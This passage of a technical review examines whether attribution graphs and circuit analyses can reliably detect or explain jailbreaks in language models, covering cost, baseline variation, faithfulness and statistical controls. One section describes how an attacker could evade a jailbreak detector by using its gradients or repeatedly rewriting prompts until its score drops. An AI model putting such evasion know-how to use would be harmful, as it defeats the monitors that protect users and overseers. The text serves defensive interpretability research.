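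Their interventions may matter more for detecting attacks. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared the graph for a toxicity probe with the graph for the next token. Removing features found only in the probe's graph cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but left the toxicity score at 101.8. A standard attribution graph can therefore omit much of how a model represents harmful content, even when a simple probe would detect that content. A graph traced from a harm probe might be a better input for an attack classifier than a standard graph.

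These studies show that graphs contain information about errors, but none shows that the connections are needed to extract it. The missing experiment is to train similar classifiers on the same labelled prompts, giving one the raw activations, another the transcoder features without edges, and a third the whole graph.

### The cost of tracing every step

A probe needs almost no extra compute because it uses activations the model already produces. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 32 H200 GPUs and then had to build a separate graph for every reasoning step. They describe their method as needing orders of magnitude more compute than the alternatives, and present it as a scientific instrument rather than a practical detector.

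Memory is also a problem. The two "out of memory" results above occurred on a GPU with 80 gigabytes. Shen and colleagues traced only selected tokens, which reduced the number of traced tokens by about two-thirds and peak memory by about half.

Attribution graphs take much longer to compute for long prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports timings for a kind of graph that needs less computation, in which each node is the model's whole internal state at one token and layer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, calculating edges took 0.32 seconds with 252 tokens and 13.3 seconds with 1,508, about a 42-fold increase for a prompt six times as long. Jailbreaks often work by adding text, so the prompts that most need checking may also take the longest to trace.

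NeuroTrace's running time is unclear. Ben Hmida and colleagues first give 15 to 25 milliseconds per image, but their detailed measurements range from 16 to 21 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long. They recommend the method for offline audits and investigations after an incident. These also seem the most realistic uses for attribution graphs, perhaps with a lightweight probe to select which prompts to trace.

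### An attacker who knows the detector

None of these classifiers was tested against an attacker trying to evade it. Ben Hmida and colleagues designed their attacks to fool only the image and malware models, and they acknowledge that attacks that also fool the detector are a crucial next step. An attacker with access to both the image model and the detector could adjust an image until the model misclassified it and the detector scored it as clean. Most of the detector is an ordinary neural network, so the attacker could use its gradients to decide which pixels to change.

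The decision trees that Zhao and colleagues used don't provide gradients, but an attacker wouldn't need them. Automated jailbreaks already rewrite a prompt repeatedly until the model complies, and they could keep rewriting it until the detector's score fell too. Nobody selected the arithmetic errors to evade detection, so the classifier's AUROC of 0.925 on them is a poor guide to how it would perform against prompts optimised in this way.

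## How much graphs differ when there is no attack

A classifier trained on thousands of graphs can learn how much ordinary graphs vary, but someone comparing a single pair can't tell. In the cake example, the clean and adversarial graphs shared about 11% of their nodes. Rewording the request or asking for a bread recipe instead would also have changed the graph, and Wagle and colleagues didn't measure by how much, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the attack.

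Researchers have measured harmless variation in both transcoder graphs and circuits found by patching, but most of the evidence is about patching circuits, and the two sets of figures aren't interchangeable. A transcoder graph explains one output on one prompt, and its nodes are features. A patching circuit usually describes a whole task, and its nodes are entire attention heads and MLP layers. To find a patching circuit, researchers score each edge on many pairs of prompts, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages. This averaging should make patching circuits more stable than transcoder graphs.

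### Transcoder graphs of similar prompts

For transcoder graphs, the largest set of measurements comes from Birardi and Paulo. They took 97 entities, such as cities and books, wrote five differently worded prompts for each, and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the resulting sets of features:

| Subject | All layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
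| Products | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Books | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Paintings | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The overlaps in the table seem to be between prompts about different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland, although Birardi and Paulo present them as overlaps between different phrasings. Five phrasings of one question make ten pairs, so 50 state-capital questions would give 500 comparisons. The published number is 1,225, which is the number of ways to choose two entities from 50, and the other three subjects follow the same pattern. Two wordings of the same question probably overlap more than prompts about different entities do.

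The figures are still useful as a baseline. Two harmless prompts that ask the same type of question typically share less than half of their features. On the graph deviation scale that Wagle and colleagues use, these overlaps correspond to roughly 0.37 to 0.56. The cake pair's deviation of 0.80 is well above that range, but it was measured with a different model, transcoders and matching rule, so it's hard to say how much of the excess is due to the attack.

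A single pair can also be unrepresentative. The Dallas and Oakland graphs, with an overlap of 0.56, were more alike than about 93% of the state-capital pairs.

Overlap was lower in late layers than in early ones for all four subjects, and for products it fell by two-thirds. Swain and Dutta found most of their refusal features in the last fifth of the model, so harmless variation may be greatest in the layers where a researcher would look for the effects of a jailbreak. Because overlap depends on the layer, a baseline measured on whole graphs doesn't apply to a graph of the first six layers.

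Features that recurred across graphs reached their highest activation on the same token in 85% to 98% of comparisons. Much of the difference between two graphs may therefore come from features that pass the pruning cut-off on one prompt and narrowly miss it on the other.

### One prompt at several pruning settings

The cut-off itself is the analyst's choice. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, traced a short factual prompt once and pruned the result at three settings:

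| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges left | Share of influence retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 625 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 98% | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 99% | 25,478 | 0.93 |

The middle row uses the thresholds that Ameisen and colleagues chose by hand. All three graphs describe the same computation, but the smallest and largest have an overlap of only 0.025. Pruning a clean graph at one setting and an adversarial graph at another could therefore make them look very different even if the two prompts were identical.

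Parekh proposes keeping only the edges that remain at every pruning setting and treating them as a reliable core. For these three settings, the core has 625 edges and retains 0.78 of the influence, the same as the smallest graph, as expected if each larger graph contains the smaller ones. The other figures also fit this explanation. The lowest and highest overlaps that Parekh reports, 0.025 and 0.27, equal the ratios of the graphs' sizes (625/25,478 and 6,917/25,478). When Parekh left out the smallest graph, the core grew to 6,917 edges, the size of the middle one. The "consensus" core is therefore just what the most severe pruning leaves, and the agreement between settings is no extra evidence that these edges matter.

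Parekh also reports that the core retains more influence (0.78) than the 625 strongest edges of the largest graph (0.73). But severe pruning alone also gives 0.78, so looking for agreement has no advantage over it on this measure.

A larger, more informative test varied the node and edge thresholds separately across 25 settings. Only 180 edges survived at every setting, and about 1,600 survived in at least half of them. One of the settings was the severe one that had left 625 edges before. If both tests used the same prompt, some of those 625 edges must have disappeared at looser thresholds. This can happen because more edges share the same total in a graph with more nodes, so an edge that passed the cut-off in the small graph may fall below it in the larger one.

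It is unclear whether the surviving edges are the ones the model depends on. In one patching test, restoring the positions in the core recovered more of the answer than restoring matched positions on 17 of 20 prompts. When the activations were corrupted in a different way, this happened on only 13 of 20 prompts, which is consistent with chance.

Using the same thresholds for both graphs avoids the worst of these problems, but the graphs may still differ a lot in size. Across 20 harmless prompts, Parekh's core ranged from 625 edges, for a question about the capital of France, to 1,288, for one about the largest planet. Even if the larger graph contained every edge of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.49. The shrinking graphs Wagle and colleagues saw in failed attacks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of graphs for harmless rewordings.

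Graphs also vary with the choice of transcoder. Parekh noted this but varied only the thresholds, and left comparisons between transcoders to future work.

### Patching circuits under rewording and resampling

Patching studies have separated the effect of new wording from the effect of new examples. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits that models use to grade text, such as rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. To see how much a circuit depends on the choice of examples, they split each dataset into random halves and traced a circuit from each half.

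At 100 edges, the two halves shared between 22% and 78% of their edges, depending on the model and the task. They would share less than 7% by chance. The lowest overlap was for restaurant and business reviews on Gemma 3 12B, with 145 pairs of prompts split between the halves. With 500 pairs, it rose to about 47%, so a good part of the instability came from a lack of data.

The researchers then reworded the instructions for three tasks on two models. The overlap was highest for one model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the original and reworded circuits shared 74.9% of their top 200 edges. Circuits from two halves of the data shared 65–70% on that task, and random circuits shared less than 5%. Rewording probably changed the circuit less than splitting the data did because the two wordings were applied to the same examples, whereas each half had different examples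 and fewer of them. The other five combinations of model and task gave overlaps of 54% to 73%.

Changing the labels in the prompt had a larger effect. Replacing "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Statement A" and "Statement B" and rephrasing the question lowered the overlap by a further 5 to 24 points at 200 edges. Feldhus and colleagues estimate the usual drop at 10 to 25 points, but the effect was less predictable in small circuits, ranging from almost nothing to a drop of 44 points at 50 edges.

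None of these changes affects what the model has to judge. A jailbreak usually alters a prompt's format far more than they do, so a large part of the difference it produces in the graph may be unrelated to harm or refusal.

The requested form of the answer can also change which components a model uses. Feldhus and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B about the same sentences twice, once for a rating and once for a yes or no. Of the 17 attention heads in the two circuits for grammar, only three appeared in both. Many jailbreaks ask for a story or a technical document instead of a plain answer, and this alone could bring in new components.

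Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuits are in GPT-2 and two small Llama models. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, so that some examples repeat and others are left out. Circuits from different resamples had a mean overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.80 for circuits from paraphrased prompts.

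The real gap is larger than these averages suggest, because the first average includes a subject-verb agreement task that the researchers never paraphrased. For the five combinations of model and task that appear in both averages, the mean overlap under resampling is only 0.43. As in the study on judge circuits, the choice of examples affected the circuit more than the wording did.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit needs a mean overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable. Only one of their eight combinations of task and model reached this threshold. It was subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, where nearly every setting they tried produced a circuit with a single edge.

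They also measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When they calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2, the standard deviation was often close to half of the mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over a dataset hides this variation, but a transcoder graph always describes a single prompt. Its edge weights measure something slightly different, so these figures don't apply to it directly. Still, a researcher who compares one clean graph with one adversarial graph has only one sample of each.

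### How the analyst's choices change a patching circuit

Méloux and colleagues also varied the resampling, edge scoring, score averaging and pruning together, for a task in which GPT-2 has to continue a date range with a later year. Across 330 circuits, 464 of the model's 32,491 possible edges appeared at least once, but only 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. They report in a figure caption that seven edges appeared in over 80%, but list only four in the accompanying table. Because the data changed along with the settings, the experiment doesn't show how much of this variation came from the analyst's choices.

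Another test changed only the method, not the data. On the same task in a Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.086. Yet the two circuits reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%.

The choice of search algorithm can matter even more. Feldhus and colleagues compared their main method with a similar one that also estimates every edge's effect from gradients, and the two shared a little over 40% of their edges. ACDC, a slower algorithm that removes edges one at a time and checks the output each time, shared only 2–3% with the main method, though this comparison used just ten pairs of prompts. There was more overlap in which heads and MLP layers mattered, at 0.16 and 0.31 in the two models tested. So a change in edges is weaker evidence of a new mechanism than a change in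 heads and MLP layers.

### Whether different edges can carry the same mechanism

If two circuits have different edges but reproduce the same behaviour, the model may contain two mechanisms, or the search may have produced two descriptions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which is true.

They needed a task that stays the same while the input changes, so they chose copying. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, the model should predict D. They filled these sequences with words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control set with a natural mix. They then ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five small Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

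The circuits looked specialised because their edges differed between word-frequency bands and the circuits for rarer words were consistently larger. A researcher who compared only structure could easily have concluded that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

Further tests gave no support for this conclusion:

- Edges found for only one band also improved performance on the other bands.
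- In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of a circuit's performance.
- Swapping internal activations between bands left the computation working, so the models seem to represent the information in the same way.

Redundancy is the likely explanation. Suppose two routes through the model carry the same signal and either one is enough. The search removes an edge if the output barely changes without it, so it can remove the first route. The second route then becomes essential and stays in the circuit. On slightly different prompts, the search may keep the first route instead. The two circuits would then differ even though the model does the same thing on both sets of prompts. Repeated runs within a single frequency band also produced different edges.

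A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak to detect real differences. To check, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. The researchers first confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. The tests that had produced the negative result then detected this difference in both structure and function. This control makes the negative result much more convincing, although the copying tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

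Accuracy also depended on how the researchers tested a circuit, because almost any circuit appears to work with many extra edges. Accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points when they kept all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, instead of only the edges ACDC had selected.

The result applies only partly to attribution graphs. A circuit tracer calculates each edge from a formula instead of searching by elimination, so tracing the same prompt twice with the same settings should give the same graph. If two redundant routes both carry influence, both can appear. But a transcoder graph shows individual features within a component, and Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test whether those features specialise. An MLP layer could appear in both circuits even if different features inside it affect the output in each. None of these studies tested whether features that appear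 in only one of two transcoder graphs are similarly interchangeable.

Some structural differences do reflect real differences in mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit found on one still reproduced the model's behaviour on the other:

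| Result | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits worked on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one did | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither did | 7 | 0.45 |

Most pairs failed in at least one direction, so a change that keeps the task the same can still change how the model solves it. But overlap was a poor predictor of which pairs would fail. Median overlap was almost identical for complete and partial success, and only slightly lower for pairs that failed in both directions.

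Overlap was more useful within one family of closely related prompts, which listed the object in each box and asked the model to name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5 7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and those for the first and eighth positions by 0.41. The circuit for the first position recovered 93% of the model's behaviour there but only 27% at the eighth. Circuits that overlapped less also differed more in function, which the researchers could tell because they had measured many intermediate cases.

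Rai and colleagues also traced a circuit from an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions. It worked well on both tasks, although neither task's own circuit worked on the other. About 28% of the mixed circuit's edges occurred in both tasks' circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. Similarly, averaging over roleplay attacks and gradual topic changes could produce what looks like a single "jailbreak circuit" but is really two combined.

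### What a sound comparison needs

The overlap between two prompts' graphs doesn't show whether the model used the same mechanism for both, whether or not one of them is adversarial. From graphs alone, a researcher can only establish whether an attack changes the graph more than other edits do, and whether successful attacks change it differently from failed ones. Answering these questions takes several sets of graphs.

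Every graph should use the same model, transcoder, pruning thresholds and target token. Repeating the analysis at two other thresholds would show whether the result depends on the choice of threshold.

Comparing graphs for several wordings of the clean prompt shows how much the graph changes when the request stays the same. Five wordings give ten pairs of graphs.

**Harmless edits of the same length.** If the attack adds a 50-token story, another prompt should add a harmless 50-token story in the same place and format. This matters most for measures that average over tokens, as in the earlier example of a feature that only looked suppressed.

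A failed roleplay attack shares its style and much of its vocabulary with a successful one, so features present in both probably don't explain why the successful one worked.

Suppose that d is any measure of the difference between two graphs, such as graph deviation. With several clean and several adversarial wordings of one request, a simple way to subtract ordinary variation is

excess = average d(clean, adversarial) − ½ · [ average d(clean, clean′) + average d(adversarial, adversarial′) ]

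where the last two averages are taken over pairs of different wordings on the same side. If the average difference between the sides is 0.60, and the averages within them are 0.40 and 0.50, the excess is 0.60 − 0.45, or 0.15. Three-quarters of the apparent effect was ordinary variation.

Shuffling the labels "clean" and "adversarial" and recalculating the excess tests whether it could be due to chance. With five wordings on each side, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two sides doesn't change the excess, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Repeating the test with harmless edits of equal length instead of the clean wordings would show whether the attack does more than add text. A third test would compare successful attacks with failed ones.

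These tests can give different results. An attack's graph might differ clearly from the graph of every rewording of the clean prompt, but not from the graph of a harmless story of the same length. The difference from the clean prompt would then be due to the story rather than the attack.

Tests on individual features need more care because a graph can contain hundreds or thousands of them. Suppose a researcher measures each feature's activation under attack and on 19 harmless variants, and flags the feature if its activation is lowest under attack. Even if the attack has no effect, this test will flag about 5% of the features, or about 50 in a graph with 1,000. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by choosing the features in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues did for their interventions, or by finding candidates on one set of requests and testing them on another.

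The requests should also be the unit of analysis, because a thousand changed features on one prompt are still evidence from one prompt. Since many measures are available, the researcher should choose one before looking at which attacks succeeded.

### Controls in the published comparisons

None of the comparisons described so far used all of these controls, but several used some of them:

| Study | Main control | Missing control |
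|---|---|---|
| Wagle and colleagues | 26 failed attacks | Rewordings and harmless edits of equal length |
| Swain and Dutta | Random features, with the text unchanged | Failed attacks and harmless edits of equal length |
| Park and colleagues | Requests refused in both tenses | Harmless requests moved into the past tense |
| Friedman and Song | Prompts that the edit to the model shouldn't affect | Attacks, which they didn't study |
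| Gurnee and colleagues | 180 other insertions of equal length | Whole graphs for the other insertions |

Wagle and colleagues' best controls are the seven failed attacks that changed the topic gradually, which all scored lower on path rerouting than the successful ones. This gap is the strongest evidence in the study, but nobody knows what a harmless change of topic would score. A conversation that moves from cooking to chemistry and then to cleaning products might well score as high as the successful attacks.

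Swain and Dutta's measurements on real jailbreaks need a baseline of harmless rewordings, though their test on a fixed prompt doesn't. They don't report how much inhibition varies across harmless rewordings, so it's unclear whether a fourfold rise is outside that range.

Friedman and Song came closest to testing against ordinary variation. When they set a minimum change for counting a node as new, most of the apparently new nodes no longer qualified. If attack graphs behave similarly, most of the "emergent" features in an uncorrected comparison could be noise.

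The best example to follow for equal-length edits comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who tried 180 insertions alongside the marker "@@". They compared only the model's predictions and the attention of a few heads, but the same design would work for whole graphs.

This kind of baseline is less necessary for the individual case studies by Lindsey and colleagues, because their evidence comes from interventions in the original model, not from counting differences. A baseline would still help to show which differences are worth testing with an intervention.

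Tracing harmless variants takes little computing time, at least for small graphs. Wagle and colleagues needed about 1.4 seconds per graph for their 500 extra pairs. At that rate, tracing 20 variants for each of their 30 attempts would have taken about 14 minutes.

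## Whether the graphs describe the model's own mechanism

Matched controls can show that an attack changes the graph more than a harmless edit does, but not that the graph is faithful, meaning that it describes the mechanism the original model uses. The graph comes from a substitute for the model, so a large, repeatable difference between two graphs can reflect how the substitute works while the original does something else.

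### An exact match that proves little

Error nodes make the local replacement model match the original model exactly on the prompt it was built for, however bad the transcoder is. Even if the transcoder's features never fired, the models would still match, because the error nodes would hold each MLP's entire output.

A transcoder can also match the model's output through a different mechanism. Suppose a model refuses only when it detects both a dangerous subject and a request for instructions, but the transcoder version refuses in response to a dangerous subject alone. Both refuse an openly harmful request, so the error nodes have little to correct. If an attack disguises the request for instructions, the model stops refusing, but the transcoder's features still push towards refusal and an error node has to cancel them. The adversarial graph would then attribute the attack's success to that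 error node, which nobody can interpret.

A better test is to change something inside both networks and see whether they respond in the same way.

### Tests on ordinary text

Ameisen and colleagues ran several tests on their 18-layer research model:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict the next token without error nodes | Same top token as the original on about 50% of selected passages |
| Share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes (completeness score) | 0.80 in one example graph |
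| Share of influence that traces back to the prompt (replacement score) | 0.61 in the same graph |
| Compare a feature's influence on later features with the effect of ablating it | Rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts |
| Make the same change in both networks and compare them one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |

The completeness score counts partial explanations, while the replacement score counts only influence that can be traced through the graph all the way back to the prompt. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at each of three steps, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence can be traced that far. Per-layer transcoders produce longer paths, so they had a much lower replacement score on the example prompt but almost the same completeness score (0.78). Both scores measure how much of the substitute model's calculation people can read, not whether the original model works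 the same way.

The ablation test does involve the original model, and a correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that features with a strong influence in the graph tend to matter in the model too. But the researchers compared absolute sizes, so the test didn't check whether the graph correctly distinguished features that activate a target from features that inhibit it. That distinction is crucial for explaining how an attack switches refusal off. In a related test, they ablated each feature and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence along all paths predicted the size of the change better than direct edges to the output did, and activation strength predicted it worst.

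The last test is the most demanding and has the least reassuring results. One layer after a change, the two networks had responded in similar directions. Over later layers, the direction of the response drifted gradually, while its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation caused the errors in size. They also held attention fixed in both networks, so the test couldn't detect differences in where the networks would attend.

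Larger transcoders reconstructed the model's activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful in this test, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a faithful graph. The results also suggest that paths across many layers are among the least reliable parts of a comparison. This is a problem for research on jailbreaks, because the attack's words enter at the first layer and many of the refusal features that Swain and Dutta found were near the last.

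Interventions in the case studies usually agreed with the graphs, probably because they were a less demanding test. The researchers changed whole groups of features and mainly checked whether the effect went in the predicted direction. In the methods paper, they also tried several ranges of layers for each group and reported the range with the largest effect on the output.

### Mechanisms already known from other methods

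A graph's faithfulness is easier to judge when researchers already know how the model does the task. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one pathway computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. This broadly agrees with an earlier study of neurons by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models add by combining many rough rules.

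Interventions mostly supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the right tens digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The method also failed in the "Aunt Sally" example, where the graph missed the attention step that earlier research on small models had explained.

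Even for addition problems, the researchers mislabelled some features when they looked only at example texts. For example, they thought a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 being added represented a sum ending in 5. They could correct such errors by checking the features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can write out every possible harmful request, so mislabelled refusal features are harder to catch.

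Tracing gives a satisfying account of only a minority of prompts, and its failures can be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming poems and found that Haiku sometimes chose the last word of a line before starting the line, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word. The same ambiguity arises when a feature appears in the clean graph but not in the adversarial one.

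### When unusual text defeats the transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues measured the average quality of their graphs on 260 short passages from a public collection of text. Jailbreaks can be far more unusual than these passages. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's and be inaccurate on unfamiliar input.

The scrambled malware request was an obvious failure because error nodes filled that part of the graph. A partial failure is more dangerous because the graph still looks readable. Take the earlier target feature with a threshold of 0.5, and suppose an attack misspells the word that activates feature A. The original model still recognises the word and passes on the same signal, but A responds only weakly:

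| Source | Clean contribution | Adversarial contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Feature B | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Error node | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The target is equally active on both prompts, and the model has done nothing different. But the path through A has lost 80% of its weight, which would count as a change in the computation under path rerouting. The problem shows up in the error node, whose share of the target's total input rose from 9% (0.3/3.5) to 54% (1.9/3.5).

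The example also suggests which parts of a graph to trust. A feature's activation is computed from the original model's residual stream, so the target feature's activation is correct even though the graph's explanation of it is not. A claim that a late refusal feature stayed active under attack is therefore safer than a claim about what activated it, though the feature's label could still be wrong on unusual text.

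The replacement score makes it easy to compare the influence of error nodes in the two graphs:

error share = 1 − replacement score

Both graphs should be unpruned and explain the same output token. The example graph above, with a replacement score of 0.61, has an error share of 39%. If the clean graph had the same share and the adversarial one had 42%, transcoder failure would probably not explain a large difference between them. If the adversarial graph had 75%, a pathway missing from it would be very weak evidence that the model didn't use that pathway. Calculating the share separately for each token position would show whether the extra error comes from the attacker's words. A third graph, for a harmless request with the same misspellings or formatting, would show whether the strange text alone is enough to raise the error share.

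Checking whether two graphs are comparable requires no new tools. Zhao and colleagues already included the influence of error nodes among the measures in their classifier, though they were looking for reasoning mistakes. The check matters most when the transcoders are poor, as several of those used by Wagle and colleagues were.

A low error share still wouldn't prove that an explanation is right. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For paired graphs, one such test could trace the same prompts in an untrained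 copy of the model, with a transcoder trained for that copy. If a measure still separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones, it must be detecting differences in the text, because an untrained model can't refuse anything.

### Circuits that work only on average

High average faithfulness can also hide serious failures on particular inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which three published circuits were least faithful. These patching circuits consisted of the original models' own components, so transcoder errors can't explain the results. The inputs were ordinary, and "adversarial" refers only to the search for failures.

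Each circuit described how a small model does one task: naming the person who receives an object, predicting the next parameter in the description of a Python function, or continuing a range of years with a later year. The researchers paired 1,000 normal inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the normal input while everything outside it carried signals from the corrupted one. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's:

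| Circuit | Average divergence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Function parameter | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The name circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Other parts of the model may become active only in such contexts. Seven of the function circuit's ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though it wasn't in the normal input. The year circuit did much better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

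This test was harsher than the circuits' original one. In the original data for the name task, for instance, the corrupted sentence changed only the names, but here it could also have a different object and place. Some of the divergence may come from those extra differences. Still, attackers look for unusual inputs, and averaging hides the results on those inputs.

A fairly small sample is enough to check more than the average discrepancy between predicted and actual intervention effects. A researcher could measure this discrepancy on 59 jailbreaks chosen at random from a large set. The chance that all 59 discrepancies fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. The largest one therefore has about a 95% chance of being at or above that percentile, which makes it a reasonable upper limit for all but the worst 5% of the set.

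### Stable circuits and specific circuits

A circuit can also matter for a behaviour without explaining it. Removing a model's first layer would probably stop it from refusing, but it would stop everything else too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore tests circuits for two further properties. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts recur across examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

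They studied six tasks in five models, with 1,000 examples of each task. For each example, they kept the top 10% of the model's parts, and a task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers and once with individual neurons:

| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
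| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. A second method of scoring importance showed a similar difference.

In the two Gemma 2 models, more than 90% of the parts in the larger circuits were MLP layers, which makes the lack of specificity less surprising. Each model has only 26 MLP layers, and an example's circuit had room for about 23 parts. Removing "the circuit for addition" therefore meant removing most of the model's MLP layers, which would damage almost any task.

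The scoring method also had a large effect. Large-component circuits from the two methods for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for two different tasks. We could learn little about how clean and adversarial prompts differ by using a different method for each.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which are closer than neurons to the nodes of an attribution graph. These circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. This fits the low overlap between transcoder graphs of similar prompts, and suggests that no choice of node fully avoids the trade-off. But the test was preliminary, covered only one model, and didn't use transcoders.

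A researcher who shows that removing a supposed jailbreak circuit restores refusal should also check that the model can still do unrelated tasks, and that removing an unrelated circuit, such as the one for addition, doesn't restore refusal just as well. These checks matter because removing connections can degrade a model's output. Mehrbod and colleagues saw repetitive openings after removing 5% of a model's connections.

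### Searching the original model

Another response to doubts about the substitute is to do without one, as Cammarata does by studying a network's own neurons.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, also work inside the original model, but with whole attention heads and MLP layers. They criticise methods based on transcoders for often failing to reconstruct the model's activations and for being expensive to set up. Their aim is to find a small set of connections that accounts for the answer to one prompt:

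1. Write a corrupted version of the prompt that lacks the key clue.
2. Estimate how much the answer would change if each connection carried its signal from the corrupted prompt.
3. Keep the highest-scoring connections, replace the signals on all the others with corrupted ones, and check whether the model still gives its original answer.

Let L be a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The score for a circuit is

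faithfulness = 1 − min( |L_model − L_circuit| / |L_model − L_corrupted|, 1 )

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it misses by at least as much as corrupting the whole prompt does. The usual patching score can be misleading. On one marketing question, L was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 on the corrupted prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. The usual score was 2.15, as if the circuit had recovered more than twice the model's performance, while the new score was 0.

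Circuits found from a question alone often worked badly, but those found from a paraphrase sometimes worked well on the original question. Wu and Barez therefore generated nine paraphrases, built a circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the one that scored best on the original. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, circuits with 1.3% of the connections in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 0.6 on average. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed 51.7% of the connections to reach that score.

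Part of this improvement may come from luck, because the same score both selects the best circuit and measures its success. Ten attempts are more likely than one to include a circuit that produces the right output by accident. When Wu and Barez compared the circuits for one sentence in GPT-2, they found a small shared core, with 66 of each circuit's 500 connections appearing in every circuit.

Their other check is more convincing. They took 32 sentences on which GPT-2 showed strong gender bias and ablated the gender-related features in the most and least faithful circuits. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the most faithful circuits and 0.23 for the least faithful, so the score does seem to help identify which circuits matter. In probability, though, even the larger reduction was only 0.06, from a starting bias of 0.54.

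Query circuits have clear advantages for studying attacks because they have no error nodes and let the model change where it attends when a connection changes. But they can't show which feature inside an MLP layer an attack affected. What the circuit explains also depends on the corrupted prompt, and a long jailbreak has no obvious corrupted version. If the method selected different paraphrases for the clean and adversarial prompts, the two circuits could differ for that reason alone. Wu and Barez describe their method and transcoder graphs as complementary, which seems right, since an attention head that matters in a query circuit could point to something the transcoder graph left out.

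### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda et al., 2025).

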